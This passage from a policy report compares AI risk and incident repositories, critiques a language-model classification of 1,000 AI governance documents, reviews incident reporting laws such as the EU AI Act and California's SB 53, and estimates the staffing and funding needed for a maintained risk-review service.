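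| Funding and conflicts | yes | partly, names one fellowship | check | partly, member governments fund the OECD |
| Plan for closure | partly, promises a notice | check | check | check |

The MIT risk repository does best on documentation. Anyone can reuse its data under a licence that requires only attribution, and its paper discloses the funder and two authors' potential conflict of interest. Its main weakness for policy use is that its literature search is old.

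The AI Incident Database has the best identifiers. Paeth and colleagues explain that its founders took inspiration from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which gives each known software flaw one standard number that companies and governments use. One of the database's taxonomies also partly addresses the problem of certainty by separating what coders know about a failure's technical cause from what they consider likely or possible. In 2024, however, coders had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents, and a taxonomy of harms to only 214. A percentage based on either taxonomy therefore describes about a quarter of the database, and that quarter may not be typical.

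The OECD monitor is the most current of the four but handles duplicates far worse than the others. It suits someone who wants early warning of a new kind of failure and will read the articles before acting. The AI Incident Database is a safer source for a specific case to cite in a speech or consultation paper, because people have edited its records.

These sources are also less independent than they seem. The MIT group's AI Incident Tracker reclassifies records from the AI Incident Database. McGregor, who launched that database and runs the organisation behind it, also advises the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A trend that appears in both the tracker and the database therefore counts as only one piece of evidence.

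### Matching the repository to the use

How much these gaps matter depends on the claim the analyst wants to support:

| Use | What it requires | Best source among these projects |
|---|---|---|
| List risks to consider | wide coverage and clear inclusion rules | MIT risk repository |
| Show that a type of harm has happened | one well-sourced record | AI Incident Database |
| Rank priorities | estimates of likelihood and severity, with certainty ratings | MIT's expert survey, cited as opinion |
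| Claim that a harm is becoming more common | deduplicated counts and data on exposure | none on its own |
| Claim that a rule will work | a measured effect from a comparable setting | none |

Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the MIT risk repository's 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The repository is good enough for this despite its old literature search, because an extra entry adds a few minutes of discussion and a missing one leaves the company no worse off than having no list.

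Some of their other suggestions require information that the repository doesn't contain. They propose that regulators address the risks attributed to human decisions through training requirements, and the 42% attributed to AI systems through technical standards. But those shares are counts of what framework authors wrote, and the repository contains no evidence that either remedy works. They also write that the repository reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable, but it can't be used to find such areas because it doesn't record likelihood, severity or the effects of mitigations.

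An auditor also needs a way to measure each risk in a particular system. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* points out that the MIT repository doesn't show how to measure any of its risks and was never meant to.

Severity ratings of past incidents are an incomplete basis for a ranking. The MIT group's tracker rates each incident on 13 types of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A low rating for psychological harm may therefore mean that the victim was unaffected or that no journalist asked about it. The scale also leaves out diffuse harms such as job losses, so a ranking based on it would put them at the bottom however serious they were.

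The group's expert survey is a better starting point because experts judged severity directly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative advises users to keep the experts' judgements about business as usual separate from those that assume practical mitigations, so anyone quoting the ranking should say which scenario it comes from.

### A real case: mapping 1,000 governance documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University have sorted the documents in AGORA by the risks they cover. An official could use this classification to look for neglected risks, but might be tempted to use it for much more than that.

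In the pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify more than 950 documents. An update in April 2026 took the total past 1,000. In the pilot, the documents most often covered governance failure, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human effort.

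Six documents are too few to test how well a model recognises rare subjects. Suppose 5% of the documents discuss interactions among several AI systems. The chance that a random sample of six includes none of them is 0.95^6, or about 74%. In that case, the test can't measure whether the model recognises the subject.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* acknowledges that the model tends to overstate coverage when a text contains governance-related language. This error distorts rare categories most. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 documents cover governance failure, 20 cover multi-agent risks, and the model wrongly adds each label to 5% of the other documents. The count for governance failure rises from 600 to 620 and the count for multi-agent risks from 20 to 69, so the ratio between them falls from 30 to about 9.

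The bottom of the ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the top. A model that adds labels too readily overstates how often neglected subjects appear, so a subject that still ranks last is probably rare in these documents. Governance failure's first place is more doubtful, because nearly every document in a governance archive contains the language that causes the model to add this label wrongly.

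Even a perfect classification would describe only this archive. Most of the documents come from the United States, and they include proposals as well as measures in force. A document can also mention a risk without requiring anyone to act on it. A congressional aide could reasonably use the map to find American provisions on multi-agent systems and then read them. But the map falls well short of proving that the world's governments neglect those systems, and it doesn't show whether a new law would help.

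The map meets several items on the checklist. The MIT AI Risk Initiative dates the snapshot (March 23, 2026), calls the patterns indicative, and says a systematic validation study is still under way. Until that study is published, an analyst should read a sample of the documents behind any figure before quoting it.

### Incidents that only authorities see

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents will produce evidence that public databases don't contain. Under the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the reports go to authorities:

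| Law | Who reports | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | companies responsible for high-risk AI systems | national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | the EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | developers of frontier models | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | developers of frontier models | New York State |

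Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish these reports, and that the two state laws don't require companies to make theirs public. The state laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. But California must publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027, which will give outsiders a total but few details.

AI reporting duties are still changing. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Reports about those systems may be scarce until then. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty outside these jurisdictions as of May 2026, but *Trust but Verify* reports that by November SB 53 had also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. An analyst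 should check the current text of each law before treating a lack of reports as a lack of incidents.

Many harms will remain outside every scheme. For example, none of these laws covers an ordinary product in an Australian clinic, such as the medical scribe that reportedly added false drug use to a patient's record. News reports and voluntary submissions may be the only record of such cases, and they favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English over slow or widespread harm.

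Authorities could help repositories without releasing any confidential reports. Epidemiologists estimate the number of unrecorded cases by comparing two incomplete lists, and a regulator could do the same. Suppose an authority has 60 reports of one type of incident, a public database has 90 for the same place and period, and 30 incidents are on both lists. The database has caught half of the authority's incidents. If it catches half of all incidents, the total is:

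60 × 90 / 30 = 180

The two lists together contain 120 different incidents, so an estimated total of 180 means about 60 are on neither. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But a newspaper story may prompt a company to file a report, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The authority should therefore present 180 as a probable minimum. The authority would have to publish only three numbers.

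More reports won't automatically lead to better safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for clearer links between incident reports and specific measures to reduce risk. An authority could ask companies for the follow-up information that news coverage rarely provides and publish the answers in aggregate for repositories to use.

### Who could run the service, and what it would cost

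Regular searches, duplicate checks and certainty ratings need funding, and published living reviews give limited help in estimating the cost. Butler and colleagues call the time commitment high but don't give hours. Their e-cigarette review needs a core team of three, paired screeners, two people to extract data from each study and a specialist to review the search terms.

The estimate below applies that arrangement to a risk repository. It assumes 500 new search results and two new documents a month, which is slightly more documents than the MIT repository has been adding. It also assumes that each document yields 23 entries, the MIT average. The times per task are guesses that a team should replace with its own.

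| Task | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Screen titles and abstracts | 500 records, two people, one minute each | 17 |
| Read full documents | four documents, two people, one hour each | 8 |
| Extract and code entries | 46 entries, two people, ten minutes each | 15 |
| Meet weekly | three people, one hour | 13 |
| Rate certainty | 40 questions a year, two people, six hours each | 40 |
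| Maintain the website, change log and corrections | | 20 |
| Total | | 113 |

This is about three quarters of a full-time post, if a full-time post is 150 hours a month. If the search returned 2,000 records a month, the total would rise to 163 hours, or slightly more than one post. The smaller estimate would cost about $113,000 a year, if a full-time post costs $150,000 including overheads. The AI Incident Database recently added about 50 incident numbers a month, which would take another 100 hours at two hours each.

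These sums are small for a government, so the harder problem is keeping the funding and staff for many years. At least three part-time staff should share the work, because two people have to code independently and one may leave.

A university has the methodological skills and can publish findings that embarrass a ministry or a company. But grants end, and students and fellows move on. Relying on a single funder can also be a weakness. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the MIT risk repository and also funds a lot of research on catastrophic AI risk, so a sceptic might suspect a bias towards such risks. Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the study, and anyone can use the published rules to check which documents they included.

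Two of the ten authors work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks and could benefit from greater concern about them. The paper credits both with supervision and editing, but not with collecting or analysing the data. Specifying their roles is much more useful to a reader than only stating that a conflict exists.

An international body such as the OECD can get funding from many governments and is less exposed to one country's elections, but its members may disagree about publishing findings that reflect badly on their own companies or policies. A national government can require companies to provide data and can combine public and confidential reports, which no university can do. But that government may also be promoting its AI industry, and a new administration can close the service or change what it is allowed to publish.

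The best arrangement is probably a university team with money from several governments and foundations, pooled through an international body and committed for at least five years. The funders could suggest questions but should have no say over the ratings. Authorities that receive confidential reports would share counts but not the reports.

The contract should also require the team to deposit every version in a public archive that it doesn't run, as the Emerging Technology Observatory does with AGORA. If funding ended, updates would stop, but users would still have the data, the identifiers and the date of the last search.
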